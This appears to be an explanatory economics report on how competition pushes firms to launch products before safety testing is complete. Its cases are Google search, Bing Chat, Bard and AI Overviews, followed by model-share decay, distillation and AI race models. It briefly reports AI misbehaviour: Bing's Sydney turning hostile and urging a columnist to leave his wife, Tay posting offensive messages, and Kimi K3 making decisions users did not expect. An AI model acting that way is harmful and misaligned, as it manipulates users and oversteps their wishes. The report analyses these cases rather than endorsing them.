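Google started in 1998, several years after the first web search engines. Yahoo, an early market leader, already had a very large audience. Google ranked pages partly by how many other pages linked to them, which gave better results. By 2009 Google handled 80% of US searches, and Yahoo had agreed to replace its own search results with Microsoft's. Google was a late entrant rather than a fast follower, and the delay did it no lasting harm.

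In *Does Quality Win?* (2009), Tellis, Yin and Niraj asked whether the best products win in high-tech markets, or whether network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, could keep an inferior one dominant. Across 19 markets for hardware, software and services, they found that both quality and network effects mattered, but quality mattered more. In a 2014 summary, they reported that better entrants became dominant within three to five years of entry.

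Ratchford (2009), in *Quality May Not Win*, found this evidence compelling for software but noted that, in theory, network effects can keep better products out. Gretz and Basuroy (2013), in *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, extended the analysis to US video games and argued that the balance between quality and network effects depends on how old a console generation is. Even where quality wins, buyers judge the quality they can see, which may not include safety.

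Later entrants in search did much worse than Google. Microsoft has spent nearly $100 billion on search over two decades, yet its search engine, Bing, has never had more than 12% of the US market. Neeva, a start-up founded by a former head of Google's advertising business, built its own index of the web and answered about 60% of queries with its own systems. It shut down in 2023 because it could not attract enough regular users.

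### Click data

A search engine learns from its users. If most people who search for a phrase skip the first result and click the third, the engine can move the third up. Google receives nine times as many US queries as all its rivals combined, according to *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025). In that ruling, the judge decided what Google must do after he had earlier found that it illegally maintained a monopoly. Of 3.7 million different phrases that people searched for on Google or Bing in one week, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. One of Google's ranking systems learns from 13 months of clicks, and Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as many.

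The extra data may improve results less than these ratios suggest. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Bing's records to measure how often users clicked on a result for new queries as Bing collected more data. This click-through rate rose with the logarithm of the number of queries, so each doubling of the data added about the same amount. The researchers estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. If that access gave Bing ten times as much data, each doubling would add only about 0.4 percentage points.

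Allcott and colleagues call this estimate speculative because it depends on strong assumptions. It is also specific to Bing, which already has a lot of data, and a newcomer would gain more from each additional query.

### Defaults and habit

Most people use the default search engine on their phone or browser. Google paid companies such as Apple and Samsung more than $26 billion in 2021 for default placement, and about half of US queries go through search boxes covered by these contracts. In 2020, Google estimated that it would lose 60 to 80% of its iPhone searches if it were no longer the default on Apple devices. But people do switch if they care enough. Google gets about 80% of searches on Windows computers, even though Microsoft's browser defaults to Bing.

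To separate preference from habit, Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 desktop internet users, recorded their searches with a browser extension and randomly assigned them to treatments.

| What Google users had to do or could accept | Immediate result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a search engine, with help to set it up | 1.2% chose Bing | |
| Take $10 to use Bing for 14 days, then choose | 58% switched | 33% of those who switched chose to stay |
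| Take $10 to use Bing for two days, with no later reminder | 81% switched | 46% of those who switched still used Bing after two months |

Few people chose Bing until they had tried it. Many then found it better than they had expected, which suggests that being the default helps Google partly by keeping people from finding out about its rivals. Habit also kept people on Bing. Among those still using it after the two-day offer, 38% said they preferred it, but 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered. Allcott and colleagues estimate that if users always paid attention, could switch without effort and judged quality correctly, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%, and Google would still have most of the market.

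The researchers secretly worsened Bing's results for some of the people paid to use it by reversing their order. These users noticed the lower quality, but Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points (standard error 2.9), so the true effect could be anything from zero to about nine points. Google's internal experiments also suggested that it could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue.

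The participants were richer and better educated than Americans in general, and the experiment left out phones, where switching may be harder. Badly ordered results are only a nuisance, whereas a dangerous answer might drive more people away. Still, this is the most direct evidence that a search company can lower the quality of its results without losing many users.

### What Google must share with rivals

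The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) weakens some of these protections. Google must give qualified competitors, at marginal cost, a list of the pages in its index, with the dates it first found and last visited each page and a spam score for each. It must also share, at least twice, the user data behind two of its ranking systems, after the plaintiffs and a technical committee settle privacy safeguards. It can keep its algorithms and ranking signals secret.

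Competitors can also license Google's search results for five years, at first for up to 40% of their annual US queries. That limit then declines to push them to build their own systems. AI chatbot companies can qualify too, and the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) names OpenAI among the firms that should have no trouble staying qualified.

Google can no longer make exclusive distribution deals, and its default deals can last only a year, but it can still pay to be the default. Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argues that the remedies therefore don't address the main problem in the case. The Bing experiment supports that criticism, since Allcott and colleagues predict that sharing click data would barely change market shares.

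The order forces Google to share knowledge with followers, but mostly about which pages people find useful. Apart from the spam scores, rivals will learn little from it about what has gone wrong in Google's products, so it will probably help them catch up more than it helps them test.

The order has been slow to take effect. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the judge refused to pause the sharing requirements because they were still months from starting. Both sides have appealed and, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, asked for a hearing as early as 9 December. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, reports that Google is also fighting a European order to share search data, saying it would expose people's private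 searches.

### Bing Chat

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot that answered many of the questions people usually put to search engines. Ten weeks later, Microsoft announced a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing. Microsoft was a follower in both search and public chatbots, but it already ran Bing and had invested in OpenAI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Microsoft begins testing a chat feature in India, under the name Sydney |
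| 2021 | Google announces LaMDA, a model built for conversation |
| 23 November 2022 | A user in India complains to Microsoft about Sydney's behavior |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces its chatbot, Bard |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft announces Bing Chat and opens a limited preview |
| 17 February 2023 | Microsoft limits Bing Chat conversations to five turns |
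| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to the public in the United States and Britain |
| May 2024 | Google adds AI Overviews to search for all US users |

The complaint from India closely matches what users found in February. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) describes a chatbot that argued, rejected feedback and became fixated on an imaginary battle involving its creator. Fortune (2023) reports that it told the user "you are irrelevant and doomed". *Fortune* could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they resembled those journalists got from Bing Chat after its launch. In the best-known conversation, Bing Chat told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

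Microsoft knew about at least some of this. According to The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023), the company had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive replies dating back to November. Microsoft told Semafor that the Indian trial had helped inform its work on the new Bing, as reported in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*. The Semafor reporter thought executives could be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but not for missing such obvious flaws. Microsoft could also have learned from Tay, a chatbot it withdrew within a day of its launch in 2016 because users had got it to post offensive messages.

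The complaint predates ChatGPT by a week, so the race with ChatGPT did not cause the faults, but it may have led Microsoft to launch before fixing them. Microsoft had tested Sydney for about two years without offering it worldwide, then announced Bing Chat within ten weeks of ChatGPT's success. Microsoft may have cut corners to launch that quickly, but it said the Indian trials used earlier models, so the arrival of a better model from OpenAI could also explain the timing.

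The fix was quick and simple. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that the trouble came after long conversations and that Microsoft responded by limiting them to five turns. Microsoft could have launched with that limit and relaxed it later. Either it tested too few long conversations, or it found the problem and accepted it. In Microsoft's defense, it had opened the chatbot only to a limited group and described the preview as a test. But that group consisted of members of the public, and they found the faults that Microsoft had missed or left unfixed.

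### Bard

Google led in search but trailed in public chatbots. It had the technology, having announced LaMDA more than a year before ChatGPT, but it had no product on the market. When ChatGPT became popular, Google sped up its work on Bard and announced it one day before Microsoft's event.

Google's advertisement included an answer from Bard that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. Another telescope had taken that picture in 2004. On 8 February, as news of the mistake spread, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8%, cutting its market value by about $100 billion.

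An astronomer could have caught the error in a minute, so it is evidence that Google hurried its marketing. It is weaker evidence of how Google tested Bard, which only selected testers could use at that point. Google waited another six weeks before opening it to the public.

The fall in the share price was also probably a smaller penalty for carelessness than it appears. Microsoft had just challenged Google's most profitable business, and the mistake may have strengthened investors' fear that Google was behind. If so, they were partly punishing Google for being slow, which would encourage it to launch sooner next time. Alphabet's shares recovered within months.

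### AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results for everyone in the United States. Within days, users were sharing answers that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. Some of the screenshots were fake, but Google confirmed that others were real. The rock advice came from a satirical article, and the glue advice came from an old joke on a forum.

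Google responded with more than a dozen changes. It made the system better at spotting nonsensical questions, reduced the system's use of satire and forum posts, and tightened the rules for health questions. Google also said that answers breaking its content policies had appeared on fewer than one in seven million different queries.

Haste explains this case less well than the others. Volunteers had been trying an experimental version for a year, and Google said it had tested the feature extensively before the launch. But almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat until people started looking for bad answers. Such faults, like a drug's rare side effects, may appear only when many more people use the product. If Google gave a billion AI answers a day and one in seven million was bad, there would be about 140 bad answers each day.

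Still, Google chose how widely to launch. It could have left out health questions or expanded more slowly while it looked for the remaining faults. It had a reason not to, because people were starting to ask ChatGPT and other chatbots questions they had once asked Google.

### Did haste pay?

The lapses did Google little harm in search. In September 2025, more than two years after Bing Chat's launch, Judge Mehta found that no existing rival had taken market share from Google. US searches on Google had risen by 1.5 to 2% since it introduced AI Overviews, even though the feature had advised people to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. However, Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots.

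Microsoft's hurry also gained it little, but the gamble may have been reasonable at the time. In 2022, Google earned about $162 billion from search and related advertising, and Bing earned $11.6 billion from search and news advertising. One percent of the combined total is about $1.7 billion, so even a one-in-ten chance of gaining that share for a year was worth about $170 million in expected revenue. The likely harm from a chatbot that behaved strangely was some bad publicity.

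In the earlier illustration, a firm whose product loses 2% of its value a week does best to skip testing if a failure would cost it less than about 22% of the value of the launch. For one whose product loses 7% a week, the threshold is about 78%.

Google's position was different because users who stay out of habit after a bad answer also tend to stay while they wait for a new feature. Suppose habit lowers the cost of a failure in the illustration from 1,000 to 200. A firm losing 2% a week would then not test at all. But if habit also lowers its weekly loss to 0.5%, it should test for about 4.3 weeks and launch with about an 8% risk of failure. A leader with loyal users therefore loses little from a short delay, and Google probably had more time than it thought.

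That reasoning holds only if chatbots were a new feature of search. If they were a new market, users had not yet formed habits, and the first popular product could win them over. OpenAI put its share of US chatbot use at about 85% in December 2024, compared with 7% for Gemini, the successor to Bard. Google had good reason to worry about entering that market late, even though its search business was barely losing users.

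## How long an AI developer's lead lasts

Two years after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI still dominated US chatbot use. A single AI model loses its lead much sooner, often within weeks. A developer considering another month of testing therefore has to estimate the delay's effect on its newest model separately from its effect on the company.

### Patents, secrecy and staff

In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied Teece's framework to generative AI and concluded that patents would do little to prevent imitation. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in a freely available 2017 paper. Much of the later work may be too abstract to patent, and patent offices move more slowly than the field.

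Secrecy protects developers better. They can withhold a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its exact training data, and the methods used to refine it. Some of their knowledge is also hard to write down. Universities teach the underlying science, but engineers learn which data and settings work mostly by trial and error. Azoulay and colleagues compare this to early genetic engineering, which spread slowly because newcomers had to train alongside the pioneers.

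Engineers take know-how with them when they change jobs, and Azoulay and colleagues expected more of it to spread as skilled staff became less scarce. A new hire can bring it to a rival before the first developer has launched anything, so several firms may be ready to launch at about the same time.

Some developers choose to give up secrecy by publishing their models. Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for an open market might be a single large company that did this, and Meta was the obvious candidate. But Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without downloadable weights, according to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026). Chinese companies have been more consistent about releasing weights. Developers have published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family.

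Contracts add a little protection. OpenAI's terms of service restrict customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms are similar, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). But a developer can enforce its terms only against customers it can identify.

### Computing capacity, data and customers

Azoulay and colleagues expected complementary assets to protect the leaders much better than patents or secrecy. They predicted that a few large companies would control the most capable models and leave newcomers to build applications on top of them.

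Computing capacity was the most obvious barrier. In 2024 Meta planned to own 350,000 advanced Nvidia chips by the end of the year, worth about $10 billion. Chinese developers with less access to such chips have nevertheless come close to the best US models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Both were near the frontier when they were released. But within days a shortage of computing capacity forced Moonshot to stop accepting new Kimi subscribers, which limited how many customers it could take from the leaders.

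Training data may protect leaders less than Azoulay and colleagues thought. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that developers train their models mainly on public text that any capable team can collect, and that only the data from refining and running a model give a lasting advantage. Taboga also emphasizes records of customers' conversations and corrections, which a rival cannot buy. In search, however, having much more user data improved results only slightly, and nobody has published a comparable measurement for chatbots.

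Established companies also have an advantage in distribution. Many firms already use Microsoft's office software and its system for managing employee accounts, so they can add Microsoft's AI tools with little extra work. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) argues that distribution matters more than the choice of model, because a platform can swap one model for another.

Brand matters most to customers who need someone to answer for mistakes. Banks and hospitals want audits, rules on data handling and a supplier they can sue, none of which comes with downloaded model weights. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) use the term "accountability assets" for the evidence, review and sign-off that make an AI system's output defensible. They argue that these assets are most valuable where checking the output is expensive and nobody else can take over responsibility for it.

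Customers also face switching costs, since they may have to rebuild connections to other software and rewrite instructions they had tuned to one model. In a theoretical analysis by Xu and colleagues, a firm adapts a developer's AI model for its own users and gets better at working with that model through experience. If that experience is useful only with that model, the developer may charge little at first to win the firm's business and earn more from it later, which makes being early more valuable. If the firm can apply its experience to other models, the developer has a harder time keeping it as a customer.

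Switching costs looked high in 2025. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to most companies' models, closed models handled about 80% of the traffic between May and September. Yet they cost about six times as much as open models, which performed about 90% as well. In 2026, by Taboga's estimates, the share handled by the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in January to 23% in July. Their traffic nearly tripled over those six months, but traffic to other models grew much faster.

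However, figures from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, suggest that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4% of the money, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*. The prediction of a concentrated market has therefore been more accurate for revenue than for use.

### How fast a model loses its share

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how quickly models lose their share of OpenRouter's revenue. They reconstructed weekly sales and prices for 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026, mostly from archived web pages. They took capability scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A version's weights don't change after its release, so it loses sales mainly because buyers find something better.

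OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, by changing one line of text, and many use several models at once. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use the developers' own apps, such as ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to switch more slowly. In its own apps, a developer usually moves everyone to the newest model at once, so the old model loses its users very quickly without the developer losing them.

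The study counts a version as frontier if it was among the most capable tenth of models on sale when it was released. Measurement starts in the fourth week because new versions need a few weeks to build up sales. After that, the median frontier version lost half of its revenue share in 12 weeks, three-quarters in 20 weeks and 96% in a year. Averaged across versions, the natural logarithm of revenue share fell by 0.070 a week, which means the share shrank by just under 7% each week.

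How quickly a frontier version loses share depends on what customers use it for. In programming, which makes up half the traffic that OpenRouter classifies, it loses half its share in nine weeks. In role-play this takes about seven months, and in translation its share does not measurably decline.

Newer versions from rival companies took about four-fifths of the share that frontier versions lost in their first year. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers move between models from the same company. Price cuts on older models explained almost none of the loss. The four-fifths figure is uncertain because it comes from only 28 versions that were still on sale after a year. It falls to about two-thirds under a different definition of a frontier version. It also depends on a model of how customers choose, because comparable rivals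 arrived more than once every two weeks, too often for Zhang and colleagues to compare weeks with and without a launch.

Their model gives a simple formula for how fast a version's share shrinks:

θ·(1 - s)·g

Here θ measures how strongly buyers respond to capability, s is the version's current share, and g is how fast the best models improve. Capability is measured in standard deviations across the models on sale. Zhang and colleagues estimate θ at 2.74, which means a model one standard deviation better than another gets about 15 times its share, other things being equal. The best models improve by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and a typical frontier version has a share of 1.6%. With these values, the formula gives a loss of 2.78 log points a year, close to the 2.56 they measured by a separate method.

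A developer's lead lasts much longer than that of a single model version. Developers carry their data, methods and infrastructure from one version to the next. When a new release put a developer ahead of the leading companies, its lead shrank by 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, about a fifth as fast as a version's revenue share. At that rate, the lead halves in 12 to 17 months. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 47 such releases, and one variant of the calculation was also consistent with no decline.

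Anthropic had the largest weekly revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks. Each of its models faded quickly, but it stayed ahead by releasing new ones.

### What a four-week delay costs

Suppose a developer finishes a frontier model and then tests it for four more weeks. Rivals move ahead during that time, so the model's share at launch is 4 × 0.070 = 0.28 log points lower, a loss of 1 - exp(-0.28), or about 24%. Counting missed sales gives the same answer, because a product whose share shrinks this fast gets 24% of its lifetime share in its first four weeks.

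This calculation assumes that rivals keep to their launch dates, that the model's share starts to decline at the average rate as soon as it goes on sale, that the model doesn't improve during the extra testing, and that it stays on sale indefinitely. If the developer's next model replaced it 20 weeks after the original launch date, regardless of when it actually launched, the delay would reduce its lifetime share by 32%.

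The loss in revenue is smaller if the market is growing, because the same share is worth more later. Subtracting the market's weekly growth rate from the 0.070 accounts for this. The table uses three growth rates that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Growth of the market in a year | Net loss per week (log points) | Lifetime revenue lost to a four-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.070 | 24% |
| Threefold, like OpenAI's revenue | 0.049 | 18% |
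| About 4.5-fold, like Anthropic's revenue | 0.041 | 15% |
| About twelvefold, like OpenRouter's revenue | 0.021 | 8% |

These figures assume that the market grows at a constant rate for as long as the model sells, even if this developer launches late. The last row is probably too optimistic, because OpenRouter has grown faster than the largest developers.

Growth has little effect on the loss in dollars, which in every row is between three and a half and four weeks of the model's initial revenue. The percentage falls only because the model earns more later. Growth is therefore a reason to test longer only if a serious failure would put those later earnings at risk. In that case the effect could be large. The weekly losses in the table range from about 2% to 7%, and in the earlier illustration a firm tested for 5.4 weeks if it lost 2% a week and 1.1 weeks if it lost 7%.

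A single delay does much less damage to the company's underlying lead. At 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, a four-week delay uses up only about 4 to 5% of it. Delaying every release does more damage. A developer with 27% of the market, about the average for the leading companies in Zhang and colleagues' data, would see its share shrink by about 15%, to roughly 23%, if it always released models four weeks later than it could. A developer avoids most of this loss if its safety team can test one model while colleagues train the next, because an extra month of testing then does not delay every later model.

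### What distillation copies

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the best answers. AsiaOne reported that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2024 selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer said the method is attractive because developers can use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

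The method works best for skills that a written answer displays fully. It works less well for long tasks in which a model must notice and correct its own mistakes. Taboga explains why with a simple calculation. If the copy departs from what the original would have done with probability ε at each step, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is

1 - (1 - ε)^T

With ε at 1%, the chance of at least one departure is about 10% for a task of ten steps and 87% for a task of 200. After a departure, the copy is in a situation its training examples did not cover, so it may fail to recover. The original learned to recover because it trained on the consequences of its own actions. A follower with enough computing power can train its copy the same way, but copying then saves it less.

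Developers also hide or summarize their models' step-by-step reasoning, which would be the most useful material for anyone trying to copy the models. Taboga argues from theory, though, and leaves open how much of a leader's advantage distillation can remove.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot, mostly on coding, using software tools and reasoning in long tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later did best on the same skills, but the company has neither confirmed nor denied training it on such data. Anthropic does not object to distillation as such, and says leading developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

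In September, three US security agencies also accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies write that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and makes their development much faster and cheaper. They also describe a gray market of intermediaries that hide where requests come from.

ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China rejected the accusations. AsiaOne reports that in earlier talks, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique but said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property. A US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models was narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

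Such copying may be hard to detect by its volume. The agencies put the material at "billions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). Even 100 billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of what OpenRouter handled in one week of October 2026.

Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, study the economics with a model of two firms. The leader sells a model of fixed quality at a fixed price per token. The follower buys n tokens of output at that price and uses them to train a model of quality

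q_max - k/n^t

where q_max is the best quality that distillation can reach, k measures how much quality is missing when n is 1, and t, which is between 0 and 1, sets how quickly more tokens help. Suppose that q_max is 90, k is 40 and t is 0.5. Then 100 units of output give a quality of 86, and a hundred times as many give 89.6. The follower therefore gets most of the benefit early. Users differ in how much they care about quality, and each picks the model that offers the best combination of quality and price.

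While the leader's price is low, raising it makes the follower copy more. Above a certain level, raising it further makes the follower copy less, because the follower can attract customers with a cheaper, worse model. If the leader or a regulator can detect large-scale copying reliably enough, a large enough penalty will always stop it, but users then lose the benefit of a cheaper rival. If detection is unreliable, the leader can distill its own model and sell the smaller version at a low price. If launching that version costs little enough, this can push the follower out of the market or deter it from copying.

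Sen and colleagues assume that a distilled model cannot match the original. Their analysis also leaves out launch dates, so it does not directly show whether distillation makes leaders hurry to launch. There is reason to doubt that it does, because copying that can start only after a launch mainly reduces the value of a lead. Distillation adds more pressure when it helps rivals build their next models sooner, because rivals will release those models whether or not the leader has finished testing.

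If the leader sells a distilled version of its model to keep a rival out, it has another model to test. The smaller model may behave differently from the original, and the leader would have a commercial reason to launch it quickly.

### How close the open-weight models are

The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations between February 2024 and May 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. At the rate the best models were improving, those gaps equal about nine months and four and a half months of progress.

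Kimi K3 arrived after that period. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's widely used index of model ability, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place. Some commentators suspect that US developers hold back finished models so they can respond quickly to rival launches, though Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this. If they do, a quick response doesn't necessarily mean rushed testing, because the developer could have tested the model before the rival's launch.

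Capability is also getting cheaper. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year, after adjusting for speed and other features. Developers rarely cut the prices of existing models, but new models offer more for the same money. At that rate, equally capable models would cost about 9% less after a four-week delay. This figure should not be added to the 24% loss of share, because better value from rivals is one reason the share falls.

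In Zhang and colleagues' model, each closed developer would lose 0.53 log points of market share a year to open-weight models and other alternatives even if all closed developers stopped improving their models. With the narrower gap, the figure rises to 1.09. At these rates, each would lose about 4 to 8% of its share if they all paused for four weeks, while a developer with 27% of the market that paused alone would lose about 15%. These figures assume that the alternatives keep improving at the old pace. If they depend heavily on distilling the leaders' models, they would slow down too.

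### When it pays to release early

The pressure to release early is greatest for developers that sell to programmers and other customers who choose mainly on capability and can switch immediately. It also grows when several companies are nearly ready to release, because a small lead can then bring a large gain in market share. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a company with 27% of the market rises to 46% if it moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead of its rivals, and falls to 14% if it drops that far behind. At the current pace, 0.3 standard deviations is about three and a half months of progress.

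Release dates are consistent with this. Anthropic, the market leader, made its frontier releases a median of one week after a rival's. All companies together released about eleven frontier versions a year, so random timing would produce a typical gap of more than three weeks. But Anthropic made only eight such releases, so the difference could be due to chance.

A developer loses less by waiting if its customers have long contracts, use the model through software they already have, or need evidence that someone has checked it. These customers may even pay for the extra testing. A thorough test report may be more useful to a bank that must justify its choice of supplier than to a programmer looking for the best score this week. A developer also loses less if it can improve the model while it waits. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an improvement of about 0.1 standard deviations would win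 back all the share lost in four weeks of waiting.

Zhang and colleagues assume that every release has a fixed cost, which includes evaluation and safety work, and show that a higher cost makes a company wait for a larger improvement before releasing a model. More demanding safety work would then mean fewer launches, but each would bring a bigger jump in capability, and the problems of a much more capable model may be harder to foresee.

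Their model also implies that competing companies release new AI models less often than would be best for companies and users combined. This doesn't justify less testing, because the calculation counts users' benefits and companies' profits but leaves out harm to everyone else.

### Does safety knowledge spread as easily as capability?

A rival can learn a good deal about a model's capabilities by paying to use it. Using the model doesn't show the rival which dangerous behaviors the developer found before launch, which fixes failed or which tests were useless. Even a million of the model's answers to coding questions contain very little of that knowledge, though an employee who changes companies can bring it along.

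Distillation may therefore copy a model's skills without its safeguards. VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* repeats Anthropic's claim that such copies lack protections against misuse for biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it has an interest in saying this. The claim is still plausible, because a follower would copy the original model's refusals only by prompting for them, and a company that wants a model that programs better has no reason to do that. A follower can add its own safeguards, but distillation lowers the cost of capability while leaving the cost of safety work about the same.

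Test results also go out of date when the model changes. A distilled copy has different weights from the original, so it may fail tests the original passed. Testing methods are easier to reuse. A follower can use a published method to search its own model for jailbreaks, and the organizations behind the new Open Secure AI Alliance say they will build and share open safety and security tools.

Developers sometimes disclose failures too. Moonshot warned that Kimi K3 can act too readily when its instructions are unclear and may make decisions the user did not expect. Any rival building a similar model can now test for this problem, though the warning doesn't include a fix.

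Leading developers have a commercial reason to share less than they could about safety testing. Azoulay and colleagues list safety procedures among the assets that protect established companies, because experience with testing makes a company more efficient at it and more credible with regulators. They add that strict safety requirements could strengthen the leaders' position. A company with this advantage gains little by teaching its rivals to pass the same tests. Drug companies similarly became less willing to report trial results after a competitor won approval.

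Nobody has measured how quickly safety knowledge moves between AI developers, so the comparison with capability is inferred from these incentives and from what a model's output reveals. If the comparison is right, an AI follower is in a worse position than a drug company that can read a regulator's summary of the leader's trials. The AI follower may be only four or five months behind in capability but still have to find most of its model's faults itself.

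## Whether leaders or followers take more risk in a race

A developer may hurry to catch up when it is a few months behind, or to stay ahead when it leads. The single-firm formula for testing time cannot show whether the leader or the follower takes more risk, because it treats the rival's behavior as fixed. In a race model, each firm chooses its best response to what the others do. Researchers have also recruited people to play such races against each other.

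### A race with a single choice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses, once, a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner's safety level is 0.4, its AI has a 40% chance of succeeding and a 60% chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 - e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e, called enmity, is 0 for a team that does not mind losing and 1 for a team that finds losing as bad as a disaster.

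If every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team always wins, but a close follower makes it take more risk. The leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth the same to the second team (a 40% chance of getting 0.5), so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake.

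If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams choose less safety. With two teams and an e of 1, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.45, and a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2. The weaker team is willing to accept an 80% chance of disaster, but it loses, so the actual chance is 55%. Its lower safety level harms nobody, because only the first AI counts. That assumption fits few real products, since the second phone or chatbot usually goes on sale too.

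More teams and more information both tend to raise the chance of disaster. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, e is 1 and nobody knows any team's capability, the chance is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If everyone knows every team's capability, the chances rise to 67% and 83%. But Armstrong and colleagues found that when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams makes a disaster less likely because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take much risk.

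*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who push a dangerous activity further without knowing the level at which it threatens them all. It reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. The danger comes from having at least two, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. All the players choose the same level of activity, and so take the same risk, even if some value the prize more than others.

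### A race in which firms can slow down

Real firms can change course when a rival does. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

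There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or rate of disasters, may rise as the leader moves further above the threshold. A firm's profit rises by a for each unit of its own capability and falls by b for each unit of its rival's. Because b is smaller than a, both firms earn more if they advance equally.

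The hazard depends only on the leader's capability, so a follower can race without adding danger until it catches up. This explains the pair of strategies that Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing profile. A firm that is strictly behind always races. The leader may race to some chosen distance above the threshold, then pause until the threshold or the follower catches up. If the leader is already too far above the threshold, it does not pause, because waiting would not be worthwhile. Two tied firms that are only a little above the threshold pause until it reaches them, then advance with it at speed g.

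Suppose two firms are tied exactly at the threshold. If both keep to speed g, their profits grow at rate g(a - b) without any danger. With a discount rate of r, the future is then worth 1/(r - g(a - b)) years of current profit to each firm. If both race forever, their profits grow at the faster rate a - b, but the hazard h works like an addition to the discount rate, and the future is worth 1/(r - (a - b) + h). The actual hazard may rise during the race, so h stands for the effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing the same value. Comparing the two expressions shows that pacing is at least as good as racing when

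h ≥ (1 - g)(a - b)

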